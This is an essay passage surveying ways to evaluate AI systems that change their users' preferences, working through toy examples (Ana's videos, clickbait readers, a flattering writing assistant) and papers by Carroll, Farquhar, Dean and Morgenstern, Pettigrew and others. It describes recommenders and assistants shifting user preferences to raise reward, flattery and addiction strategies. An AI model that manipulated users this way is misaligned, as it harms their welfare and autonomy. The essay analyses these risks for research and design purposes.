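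The two groups also differ in what they are trying to protect. Θ* has no time index, so Everitt and colleagues always have a fixed intended reward function for judging whether a change is tampering. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' moods to collect more likes, and they treat this as tampering, assuming that the intended task is to serve useful content. But if what is useful depends on the user's preferences, and the algorithm has changed those preferences, the designer no longer has an independent Θ* for making that judgment.

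### Assistants that learn with a delay

In practice, an assistant learns about its user from past conversations, so its picture of the user's preferences may lag behind the current ones, falling somewhere between them and the initial ones. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) studied how this delay could affect a population by simulating 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant.

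Each user's values V are a point in a space of 60 dimensions. Of these, 40 stand for values that matter across society and 20 for values specific to local groups. Another point, E, stands for the values that would serve the user best in present social conditions. It drifts by 0.002 per step, and in some simulations it also jumps suddenly. The assistant keeps a model M of the user's values and updates it as follows:

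M(t+1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t).

The learning rate λ is 0.1 by default. At 0, the assistant would keep the user's initial values forever, and at 1, it would always be one step behind the user's current values.

Users' values change in four ways. They fluctuate at random, move toward the average values of the user's social contacts, move toward E at a rate w as the user learns from experience, and move toward M with a strength α because the user talks to the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but they acknowledge that it can also be seen as a type of AI influence.

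When the assistant pulled harder on users, they fell further behind a changing society and their utility dropped. After a jump of 0.8 in the best values, populations with a stronger pull (a higher α) took longer to return to 90% of their earlier utility. Recovery times rose most sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, because the assistant was then pulling hard toward an outdated picture.

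In a more extreme test, with a jump of 1.5, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 remained stuck. Its members still used their assistants heavily, because people in this model use an assistant more the better it matches their own values, even if those values no longer suit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

Their equations for a single user show why the match is a bad measure. Suppose E moves in a straight line at speed v, and leave out social contacts and random fluctuations. The system settles into a state in which

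- the distance from the user's values to E is v × (α + λ) / (λ × w), and
- the distance from the user's values to the assistant's model is v / λ.

With the default values v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user lags by 0.04 if the assistant has no influence, by 0.08 at α = 0.1 and by 0.24 at α = 0.5. The distance between the user and the assistant's model is 0.02 in every case, so an evaluator who only checked how well assistants knew their users' current values would give them all the same score.

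When λ is exactly 0, there is no such settled state. The user's values move at only w / (α + w) of the speed of E, which is one third with the other parameters at their defaults. The user therefore falls further behind E forever, and this lock-in happens without any system planning it.

Tomašev and colleagues also tried lowering α and raising λ when the user's values were far from E. Lowering α alone let the user adapt, but the assistant's outdated model pulled them back once α recovered. Raising λ as well, so that the assistant learned faster, largely removed that problem. Nobody can observe the distance to E directly, so a real assistant would need a substitute for it. In another version, where institutions followed the population's values, strong assistants also slowed the change in social conditions, because the lagging users held the institutions back.

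The simulation can't show whether real assistants anchor people to their pasts, because Tomašev and colleagues wrote the pull toward past values into the equations. Their measure of utility also assumes that users' values should move toward E. They concede that some changes in social norms are harmful, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant that slows its users' adaptation might then protect them. They therefore score users by a standard that isn't drawn from any of the users' own preferences, and their case against anchoring depends on whether that standard is right.

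### How far ahead the system looks

Another way to limit influence is to change the horizon H and leave the judge alone. The most drastic version is the myopic objective, in which the system maximises only

E[ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

at each step and gives no weight to anything later. Some researchers, such as Krueger and colleagues in 2020, recommended short horizons as a safeguard. Others gave examples in which a one-step system still had a reason to influence people, or argued that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that the length of the horizon matters in several ways at once.

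A short horizon limits what the system can learn. If teaching someone a difficult idea or wearing down their resistance takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step runs can't learn to do either. A longer horizon makes new kinds of influence possible without removing any of the old ones.

The horizon also affects whether influencing Bob is better than doing nothing. Judged by current preferences, always influencing him earns 100H − 200 over H steps, while doing nothing earns 10H. Influencing him earns less over one step (−100 against 10) and over two (0 against 20), but more over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows by 90 with each further step.

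Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for what they call 2-reward problems. Such a problem has finitely many states and two preference states, and nothing in it is random. The user changes only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state, and can never change back. For any policy, let r̄ be the long-run average reward per step by current preferences. The theorem applies if some policy has an average after the change that is higher, by more than some positive amount ε, than the best average available without ever causing the change:

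r̄(after influence) − max r̄(never influencing) > ε.

In that case, for a long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal by current preferences influences the user.

A system with finitely many states and no randomness must eventually repeat itself, so each policy ends in a cycle and has a long-run average. The proof uses a policy that takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, causes the change, and then follows the policy with the high average. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, whose effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. The new policy therefore has the same high average as if the user had been influenced from the start. For large enough h, its total over h steps exceeds that of any given non-influencing policy by more than ε × h. Because there are finitely many non-influencing policies, one horizon is long enough for all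 of them.

The theorem applies to Ana, who becomes a sports fan for good, but not strictly to Bob, who can return to his natural state. The five evenings of sport before Ana changes give her 3 points less in total than cooking would have. Each later evening gives her 0.1 more, because sport is then worth 0.9 to her, whereas cooking was worth 0.8. The totals are equal after thirty-five evenings, and over any longer horizon making her a fan gives the higher total.

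An evaluator has the same difficulty when choosing how many evenings to count. Over thirty evenings, cooking throughout scores 0.5 more than sport throughout. Over forty, sport scores 0.5 more, with 32.5 against 32. The two comparisons differ only in when the evaluator stops counting. The theorem's condition also sets no minimum advantage, so a difference of 0.001 per evening would be enough, given sufficient time. Nor does the condition depend on whether Ana would have objected beforehand to the change in her preferences.

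### When looking one step ahead is worse

These results seem to favour short horizons, but a short horizon can hide the harm that influence does. The standard example is a news service whose clickbait eventually leaves readers disillusioned.

Suppose a trusting reader's reward is 8 for clickbait and 5 for news. A disillusioned reader's reward is 0 for clickbait and 1 for news, and the reader's trust never returns. A service that looks one step ahead shows clickbait first, which disillusions the reader, and then shows news. Over three steps it earns 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 by the reader's current preferences, while showing news throughout would have earned 15. The loss here comes from looking only one step ahead, since a service that looks two steps ahead would begin with news.

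Judging by initial preferences makes the clickbait problem worse. The initially trusting reader values clickbait at 8, so clickbait always scores 8 by this standard, and the best policy shows only clickbait even after the reader has become disillusioned.

A longer horizon doesn't remove clickbait completely if the run has a fixed end. The best three-step policy by current preferences shows news twice and then clickbait, for a total of 18, because the reader becomes disillusioned only after the evaluation ends. Carroll and colleagues therefore distinguish the length of a run from how far ahead the system plans. A system that replans at every step, always looking two or more steps ahead, never reaches a last step and shows news indefinitely. In the three-step example, it would have a regret of 3, which would penalize it for keeping the reader's trust.

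A longer horizon does not consistently make influence more or less attractive. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influence gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, then 8, falling by 1 each step, while doing nothing gives 1 at every step. The preference change is impossible with a horizon of one step. Influence is possible but worse than doing nothing for horizons of two to five steps, the best choice for six to fifteen, and worse again from sixteen onward. In another example, influence is best for every odd horizon and no even one. Carroll and colleagues expect real systems to switch back and forth much less often.

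But real systems can influence people in many ways, each with its own drawbacks and delays. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that a test there supported the idea that clickbait harms long-term engagement. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to make its users addicted, which takes longer to achieve and longer to be rewarded. When they wrote, it was still an open empirical question whether recommenders in use find harmful long-term strategies of this kind.

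## Judging by uninfluenced or idealized preferences

A system can change its user's current and final preferences, and it can hold the user to their initial preferences long after those have changed. An evaluator could instead judge the system by preferences it can't affect, such as those the user would have had without it or those of a better-informed version of the user. Or the evaluator could stop looking for the right preferences and set rules for how a system may change the user's preferences.

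### The preferences the user would have had

Carroll and colleagues define a natural-shifts objective:

E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

At each step, the evaluator works out how likely each preference state would have been if the system had done nothing, then averages the rewards using those probabilities. If the user's preferences would never have changed without the system, this is the same as judging by initial preferences.

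Judging by natural preferences and judging by initial preferences give different results when preferences would have changed anyway. Suppose a World Cup makes Ana a sports fan after the fifth evening, whatever the service does. By her natural preferences, five evenings of cooking followed by twenty-five of sport are worth 26.5, while thirty evenings of cooking are worth 11.5 and so have a regret of 15. An evaluator using her initial preferences would have called the thirty evenings of cooking ideal.

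Now suppose there is no World Cup and the service makes Ana a fan by showing her nothing but sport. Her natural preferences are still her old ones, so the regret is 18, the same as when judged by her initial preferences. The service gains nothing by changing her. But the standard also ignores her new preferences. Even if the service made Ana a fan by an honest mistake, the best policy from then on, by this standard, would be to show her cooking, which she now values at 0.3.

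An AI judged by natural preferences, those a person would have had without its influence, gets no credit for improving anyone's preferences through teaching or therapy. Charlie, for example, initially approved of his unhealthy habits of thought but might have come to question them by himself after a year. If a therapy chatbot helps him do so in a month, his natural preferences still favor the old habits for another eleven months, and the chatbot loses reward whenever it works against those habits.

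The standard also permits some harmful influence. Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the assistant's best policy by this standard is to make him one, although he will hate it. A reader who saw only news would have kept trusting the service and rating clickbait at 8, so the best policy is to always show clickbait.

### Banning influence

Carroll and colleagues also consider judging by current preferences while forbidding the system to influence them:

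maximise E[ Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

The table shows the best policy under each standard in five of their examples.

| Example | Natural preferences | Current preferences, no influence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Diana on the couch | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Derek the would-be poet | Make him a poet | Do nothing |
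| The news reader | Show clickbait | Show news |
| The man who drinks too little water | Frighten him into a higher target | Do nothing |

Nobody's preferences in these examples would change without the system, so the examples can't show the advantage of natural preferences over initial ones. They do show how cautious the ban is, because its best policy in every row is inaction, which for the reader means the default of news.

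Effective therapy breaks the rule because it changes how the patient thinks. Charlie's chatbot could book his appointments, but it couldn't change how he thinks any sooner than he would have changed by himself. Because θ includes beliefs, an assistant might also break the rule by telling someone that their train is cancelled. The evaluator could move beliefs out of θ and into the state of the world, but the rule would then allow the assistant to spread false beliefs as freely as true ones. The rule makes most sense for systems that people don't use to change themselves, such as a calendar or a map.

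A system can also satisfy the rule while interfering a great deal, because the rule compares only probabilities. Suppose Ana has an even chance of becoming a sports fan without the service, depending on whether a friend invites her to a match. The service could make her a fan whenever the friend doesn't invite her and put her off sports whenever the friend does. Her chance of becoming a fan would still be one half, although the service would have reversed the outcome every time. To detect this interference, an evaluator would have to know what would have happened to Ana in each case without the service.

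Evaluators can't tell from regret alone whether a system broke the ban on changing preferences, so they have to report any breach separately. Over forty evenings, the best policy that leaves Ana's tastes alone is cooking every evening. Sport every evening scores 0.5 higher by her current preferences, so the service that converts her to sport has a regret of −0.5.

### Keeping preferences where they are

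A recommender could also earn its reward directly for leaving preferences unchanged. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study this in a model where people move toward things they like. A list of numbers pₜ describes the user's tastes at time t, with one number for each attribute, such as a film genre. Another list q describes each item. All the lists have length 1 when treated as arrows, so only their directions matter. The user's rating of an item is the inner product pₜ·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After the user sees item qₜ, their tastes become

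pₜ + η (pₜ·qₜ) qₜ, rescaled to length 1.

The step size η sets how impressionable the user is. A liked item has a positive rating and pulls the user's tastes toward it, while a disliked item pushes those tastes away.

Dean and Morgenstern compare two choices of reward rₜ: the user's rating, pₜ·qₜ, and stationarity, pₜ·p₀, which measures how close the user's current tastes are to their initial ones. Neither reward can exceed 1, so regret is the sum of 1 − rₜ over all rounds.

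The two rewards can lead to opposite judgments of the same recommendations. Suppose a service repeatedly shows a user an item at 60 degrees to their tastes, with η = 1. The user's ratings go 0.5, 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and on toward 1, so total regret under the ratings stays below 0.86 however long the run. Judged by stationarity, the service eventually loses nearly half a point in every round, because the user ends up almost 60 degrees from their starting point.

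Dean and Morgenstern call maximising ratings "almost trivial" in this model, because the service only has to find one item the user likes a little and keep showing it. Low regret is therefore poor evidence that the service learned what the user liked.

Keeping tastes still is harder, and they do it by choosing items at random from a mix that leaves tastes roughly where they are. For instance, the service could pick at random between two items that lie 30 degrees to either side of the user's tastes. The items' sideways pulls cancel on average, and the user rates each at about 0.87. If the catalogue is varied enough and the service knows the user's initial tastes, their method's stationarity regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also give conditions under which a service can work out those initial tastes from ratings, even though showing items to collect ratings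 changes the user's tastes.

But a service can score perfectly on stationarity without pleasing anyone. An item at 90 degrees to the user's tastes gets a rating of 0 and doesn't change those tastes. If the service shows only such items, it has no stationarity regret, but its regret measured by ratings grows by one point each round.

Stationarity also penalizes preference changes that the system didn't cause. No such changes occur in this model, because only recommendations change people's tastes. In practice, if a World Cup had made Ana a sports fan, a service could raise its score by pulling her back toward cooking. Stationarity would also lower a good teacher's score for every lesson that changed what a student cared about.

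### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the system affect preferences but stop it from gaining by doing so. They divide the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part. The delicate part, which might include a person's political beliefs, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose.

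An ordinary agent counts every way in which an action could raise its reward, including any change the action makes to the delicate state. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the delicate state. To calculate it, the designer chooses a default action ā and predicts the course Z that the delicate state would take after it. The value of another action a is then

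E[ total reward | the agent takes a, but Z develops as it would have after ā ].

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. A path-specific agent, whose designers treat the person's position as delicate, plans as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. It therefore assumes that pushing won't clear the way, so it takes the long path and gets 1.

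If the person is already in the river, the path-specific agent takes the short path, because it makes each new plan from the current situation. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for each push, the ordinary agent scored −1, the path-specific agent scored 1, and the path-specific agent that sometimes acted at random scored 0.9.

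By contrast, the natural-shifts objective is based on a hypothetical user who has never had the system. A path-specific service that had accidentally made Ana a sports fan could work from her new tastes and show her sport. That seems more considerate than showing her cooking forever, but many small accidental changes can then add up, each becoming the starting point for the next.

The objective allows teaching, but a tutor gets no credit for rewards that come from changing what the student wants. It doesn't protect Derek, because making him a poet still looks like a good idea if the assistant plans as though his ambition will last.

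Most importantly, the objective doesn't address side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not chosen to change it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. A person's politics might be stable in this sense, but if the articles that interest them most also happen to radicalize them, a recommender can cause harm just by choosing interesting articles.

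Farquhar and colleagues designed their simulated news recommender to be unstable. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations. They tried three ways of predicting the preferences: holding them at their starting values, assuming that each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular at every step, and simulating what a default policy would do.

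All three safeguards slowed preference drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and the simulated default policy did slightly better than the other two. None stopped the drift, partly because a recommender that accurately predicts someone's favourite topic shows it to them more often. Another safeguard, which moved recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first by slowing down learning. It later made the recommenders more accurate, and they ended up causing more drift.

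An evaluator could use the same calculation to score a system, but would have to supply the missing part. Beyond a single time step, experiments can't measure these path-specific effects without further assumptions, because nobody can observe a user who receives one set of recommendations while their preferences develop as if they had received another.

### What a better-informed self would want

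All of these standards accept whatever preferences the user has, or would have had, without the system. Some of those preferences rest on mistakes. Carroll and colleagues define a privileged objective, in which the evaluator picks one preference state θ* and scores everything by it:

E[ Σₜ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

Philosophers have long debated what such a θ* could be. In 1952, Roderick Firth analysed moral judgments in terms of the reactions of an ideal observer who knows all the relevant facts and can vividly imagine everyone's experiences. Richard Brandt's 1959 version is closer to an ordinary person who is well informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. But both are accounts of right and wrong, and an impartial judge of Ana's evenings might care mainly about how much noise her neighbours have to put up with.

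Peter Railton applied the idea to a person's own good in *Moral Realism* (1986). In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton's informed self acts as an adviser, judging what would be good for someone who lacks his knowledge. A simple privileged objective can fail to distinguish what the informed self would want for himself from what he would want for the actual person. An Ana who knew everything about cooking might find beginners' videos dull but still want the actual Ana to watch them. To represent that advice, R_θ* must depend on the preference state of the person receiving the videos as well as that of the adviser.

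In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should pursue humanity's idealized preferences, a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would hold back where these wishes conflicted. Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning can apply to one person.

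David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised the best-known objections to full-information accounts. Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed judge would need to know what each possible life is like from the inside, but no single mind can hold all this knowledge at once. Not knowing about the alternatives is part of what some lives are like. If the judge tries out the lives one after another, each will affect how the judge experiences the next. If the judge forgets each life before beginning another, comparing them still requires bringing the memories together.

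Rosati argued in 1995 that people always take in information from some point of view, and that their character affects what they make of it. Someone who had absorbed enough information to judge every possible life might be so different that their wishes would have no special authority over the original person.

The best reply to both is to idealize preferences less. Lonnie needs only one fact, and learning it wouldn't turn him into someone else. An evaluator could judge an assistant that gave a user false information about a medicine in the same way. This approach helps much less in deciding whether Ana should become a sports fan or Derek a poet. Derek, for example, already accepts that poetry won't make him happy and wants it anyway.

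### Calculating regret against an ideal

To calculate regret against θ*, an evaluator needs numerical rewards for the policies under comparison. That means settling several questions:

- Whose preferences are the starting point? Natural Bob and influenced Bob might still disagree after learning the same facts.
- What does the idealized person learn, in what order, and how vividly?
- When does reflection end? A person's view after a week may differ from their view after ten years.
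- Does the idealized person choose for themselves or advise the actual one?
- By how much do they prefer one outcome to another? Regret needs amounts, whereas someone's approval or ranking of options doesn't supply them.

Reasonable answers can lead to different verdicts. Suppose one idealized Ana has read widely about all three subjects and rates an evening of news at 0.8, cooking at 0.7 and sport at 0.6. Another has also followed a team for a season and rates sport at 0.9, news at 0.8 and cooking at 0.4. Over thirty evenings, the regrets are:

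| Policy | Ana who has read widely | Ana who has also followed a team |
|---|---|---|
| News throughout | 0 | 3 |
| Cooking throughout | 3 | 15 |
| Sport throughout | 6 | 0 |

The two idealizations disagree about which month is best, but both rank news above cooking. An evaluator who can't choose between them can still report that a service showing only cooking did worse than one showing only news. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where extrapolated wishes agree. The more idealizations the evaluator includes, the fewer comparisons they will all agree on.

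Carroll and colleagues doubt that people can reach these ideal states, especially Firth's. The formula still works, since θ* doesn't have to be reachable, but nobody can then ask the idealized Ana whether her ratings are right. Adding her to the test for normative ambiguity can also make a clear case ambiguous, if she favours a policy that none of the reachable Anas would choose.

The alternative is to infer θ* from what ordinary people do, correcting for their errors, which requires knowing what those errors are. A program designed on the assumption that people are good at getting what they want may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Under the assumption that the player is bad at chess, the same moves fit a desire to win. Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that behaviour alone can't, in general, reveal both a person's goals and their biases. They also question whether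 a single true reward function exists.

Even if θ* is right, a system can push its user's preferences away from it, as Derek's assistant does if the evaluator privileges his ambition. So an evaluator who knows exactly what an ideal self would want still has to consider the actual person who lives with the results.

### Rules for how preferences may change

In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024), Nora Ammann instead argues that people's values are malleable and that only some ways of changing them are legitimate. On her view, legitimacy has much to do with whether people can determine their own values as the change takes place. Five evenings of matches carry out Ana's plan if she asked the service to help her get into sport, but not if the service hid everything else until she gave in. The viewing record and the ratings could be identical in both cases, so an evaluator would also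 need to know what Ana asked for and what else she could have watched.

One objection is that a system could first make Ana want to become a fan and then ask for her permission. The evaluator could apply the same test to that change and each one before it, but would eventually reach her childhood, when other people shaped most of her values. Legitimacy may therefore have to be a matter of degree. But an evaluator can still check whether the system lied, hid options or ignored requests to stop, which is easier than establishing what an ideal self would want.

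Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn concerns of this kind into mathematical constraints. In their model, people's preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and interaction with technology helps to form them. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five conditions:

- Inner coherence limits the total conflict between the layers over time.
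- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events when they look back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far the person's preferences move from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors behind the person's preferences are not expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this one.

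These conditions can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though the two have identical rewards. If the conspiracy theories are false and Bob comes to believe them, the system violates epistemic integrity, while a trainer that honestly encourages Diana to exercise does not. Reflective endorsement alone wouldn't protect Bob, since he approves of the theories by the end. Ana is protected mainly by the limit on influence, because becoming a sports fan isn't a factual error and so doesn't violate epistemic integrity.

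That limit has some odd consequences. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time t as the distance between the average preference state under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] ).

The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed δ_max. Suppose a lesson moves a student 0.1 from the baseline and the effect lasts. Every later step then uses another 0.1 of the budget, even if the student doesn't move again, so the sum exceeds a budget of 3 after thirty steps. A lesson that the student soon forgets uses much less of the budget. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but in the formula it limits the distance from the baseline, so a slow change can exceed it too.

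Averaging also hides some influence. If a system is equally likely to push a person toward either of two political extremes, the average may not change.

An evaluator could fix both problems by measuring how much each person's preferences change from one step to the next, relative to a baseline. The choice of baseline matters more. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. If an AI tutor then changed its students' preferences exactly as a human tutor would, its measured influence would be zero, and the rule would no longer forbid effective teaching. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence.

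*Constructive Alignment* is a sketch and includes no experiments. It leaves open how to measure the distances, where to set the limits and how to estimate well-being. An evaluator could calculate regret against the best policy that meets the conditions, but which policy is best would still depend on the estimate of well-being.

### Judging by the norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for human values, partly because a ranking of options leaves out people's reasons, and partly because some values may have no common scale. Rational choice theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those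 standards.

Roles help an evaluator judge an AI that changes preferences, because people already expect different kinds of influence from different roles. A tutor is supposed to change what students believe, and perhaps what they enjoy, but not to recruit them to a political party. A therapist may challenge Charlie's habits of thought but shouldn't make him dependent on therapy. A personal trainer that nudges Diana is doing its job, whereas a news feed that did the same might not be. The evaluator can make these judgments without first deciding whether Diana's real preferences are the ones she had before the nudging or after it.

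The evaluator could still calculate regret by comparing the system with the best policy that respects the role's norms. But the comparison would need some measure of how well the system did its job, such as how much a student learned. The user's satisfaction could be one part of that measure.

Existing norms can be vague or bad, and some AI systems have no close human equivalent. An advertiser can follow the accepted practices of advertising and still manipulate people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that this is why people need to negotiate the standards, and that people who disagree about what is good can often agree on what a tutor may do.

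A harder objection is that AI can also influence the negotiators' preferences. One user's assistant has little power over norms that thousands of people have agreed on, so those norms have an advantage over the user's own ratings. That advantage shrinks if most of the negotiators use the same assistant. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants that strongly influenced a whole population also held back the institutions that followed the population's values.

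## Judging by several preference states at once

An evaluator who can't justify judging by one preference state can use several. The evaluator could accept only the policies that are acceptable under every state, compare policies by a weighted sum of their scores, or choose the policy whose largest regret across those states is smallest.

### Requiring agreement

Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if every preference state the user could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

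EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for all θ in Θ.

This condition is weaker than the test for normative ambiguity, which checks whether one policy is best by every preference state. It also permits influence, as long as the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by both the old and new preferences.

Inaction always passes, so the rule alone doesn't require a system to be useful. Carroll and colleagues therefore add Pareto efficiency and call the combined standard ParetoUD. A passing policy is Pareto-efficient if no other passing policy is at least as good according to every preference state and better according to at least one.

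Suppose a student uses a writing assistant. She starts out wanting to write better, but she could come to care mostly about praise. Her two preference states value the assistant's options as follows:

| Policy | Original preferences | Praise-seeking preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Teach | 5 | 2 |
| Flatter | −3 | 8 |

Flattery fails because her original preferences rate it below doing nothing. Teaching is the only one of the three policies that meets ParetoUD, because both preference states rate it above doing nothing.

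The result changes if the assistant can choose at random. If it flatters with probability q and otherwise teaches, the expected value is 5 − 8q by her original preferences and 2 + 6q by her praise-seeking ones. The first value stays at or above zero until q reaches 0.625, so the assistant may flatter her up to 62.5% of the time. More flattery raises the second value and lowers the first, so no mixture in this range is better than another by both sets of preferences. All of them therefore satisfy ParetoUD, from values of 5 and 2 with no flattery to 0 and 5.75 with the most flattery allowed, and someone else must choose among them.

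Carroll and colleagues say the standard guarantees that no self is harmed. When a policy chooses actions at random, this guarantee holds only on average. If a student happens to get flattery, the outcome still scores −3 by her initial preferences.

For Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, only inaction passes. Under his natural preferences, inaction scores 110 points more than influence at every step, so any policy with some chance of influencing him scores below inaction, however much influenced Bob would enjoy the result. The same is true of Diana and her trainer. Whenever inaction is the single best policy under one reachable preference state, no other policy can pass. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers in this position should ask whether to build the system at all.

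Preferences that only a harmful system would produce also get a veto. Suppose a therapy chatbot could make Charlie dependent on constant reassurance. If he were dependent, he might rate honest therapy below no therapy. Because the chatbot could make him dependent, that rating rules out honest therapy, even if honest therapy would never make him dependent.

The result also depends on what counts as inaction. If Ana's video service would show cooking by default, the only policy that passes is cooking every evening, because it is the best policy by her original tastes. If the default is news, cooking every evening fails. Thirty evenings of news are worth 15 to Ana, both by her original tastes and as a sports fan, but as a sports fan she values thirty evenings of cooking at only 9. A month with fifteen to twenty evenings of cooking and sport on the rest passes.

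### Approval that depends on the steering

A less strict rule would consult only the preferences people have afterwards. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) defends a test of this kind, which Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed for nudges. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options, and it passes the test if it makes people better off by their own judgment.

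The test works well when people already know what they want. A man who keeps forgetting his heart medication is glad to get a text message reminding him. But Sunstein also describes Mary, who gets a cheap health plan with limited coverage unless she picks another. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default were instead an expensive plan with better coverage, she would feel the same way about that one. He also describes Thomas, who can't decide whether to have an operation and follows his doctor's advice however the doctor frames the risks.

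If an evaluator scored Mary's plan by the preferences she ended up with, the regret would be zero in both worlds. Her approval therefore gives no reason to choose one plan over the other. Sunstein replies that the test still rules some options out, because an employer who steers people toward salad has failed if they dislike the salad. To choose among the rest, he suggests investigating people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people pick when they must choose actively.

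Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy with their choice either way. They think measures of welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the goods can be compared. Suppose an assistant persuades a user to emigrate, and a year later the user says it was the right decision. An evaluator would also need to know what similar people say after an assistant has persuaded them to stay. If both groups are glad, the evaluator can't tell from their answers which advice was better.

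People may even approve of a choice that there was good reason to avoid. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives a version of an example by Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait, but that future gladness seems a bad reason for not waiting.

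Asking people both before and after the choice would protect Deborah, who currently prefers to wait. Pettigrew shows that this can fail too, using two people who are deciding whether to adopt:

| Person and time | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
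| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers adopting to remaining child-free, both before and after adopting, so adopting is unambiguously desirable if remaining child-free counts as inaction. Yet after adopting, this person will value their life at only 12, whereas they would have continued to value a child-free life at 120. The unanimity criterion does not reflect this drop because it never compares the values assigned by one self with those assigned by another.

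### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's answer is to make that comparison. In his view, someone making a decision acts on behalf of all their selves, much as a government acts for citizens with different values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, scores each possible history h of a person's life by

U(h) = Σᵢ αᵢ(h) × uᵢ(h).

Here uᵢ(h) is how much the self at time i values the whole history h, and αᵢ(h) is the weight given to that self. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected score, using their current probabilities. Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs. Beliefs at every age are meant to match the same facts, so a rational person's current beliefs already take account of what they know about their earlier and later ones. He thinks there is nothing comparable that values at every age are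 meant to match.

Suppose each would-be parent gives three quarters of the weight to their present self and one quarter to their future self. For the happy parent, adopting scores 38 and remaining child-free scores 12. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 99 and remaining child-free scores 120. Both results reverse those of the unanimity rule, under which the happy parent would not adopt and the unhappy parent would.

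The happy parent's result hardly depends on the weights, because 128 is so large that any weight above one thirtieth on the future self favours adoption. This is a problem when an AI system can produce such a large number by creating a new preference intense enough to outweigh the old ones.

Pettigrew gives some guidance on setting the weights. A person should normally give every self some weight, except one whose values they find morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision will affect disproportionately. They are also allowed, but not required, to give less weight to a future self they hardly recognise. Within these limits, the person can set the weights as they choose.

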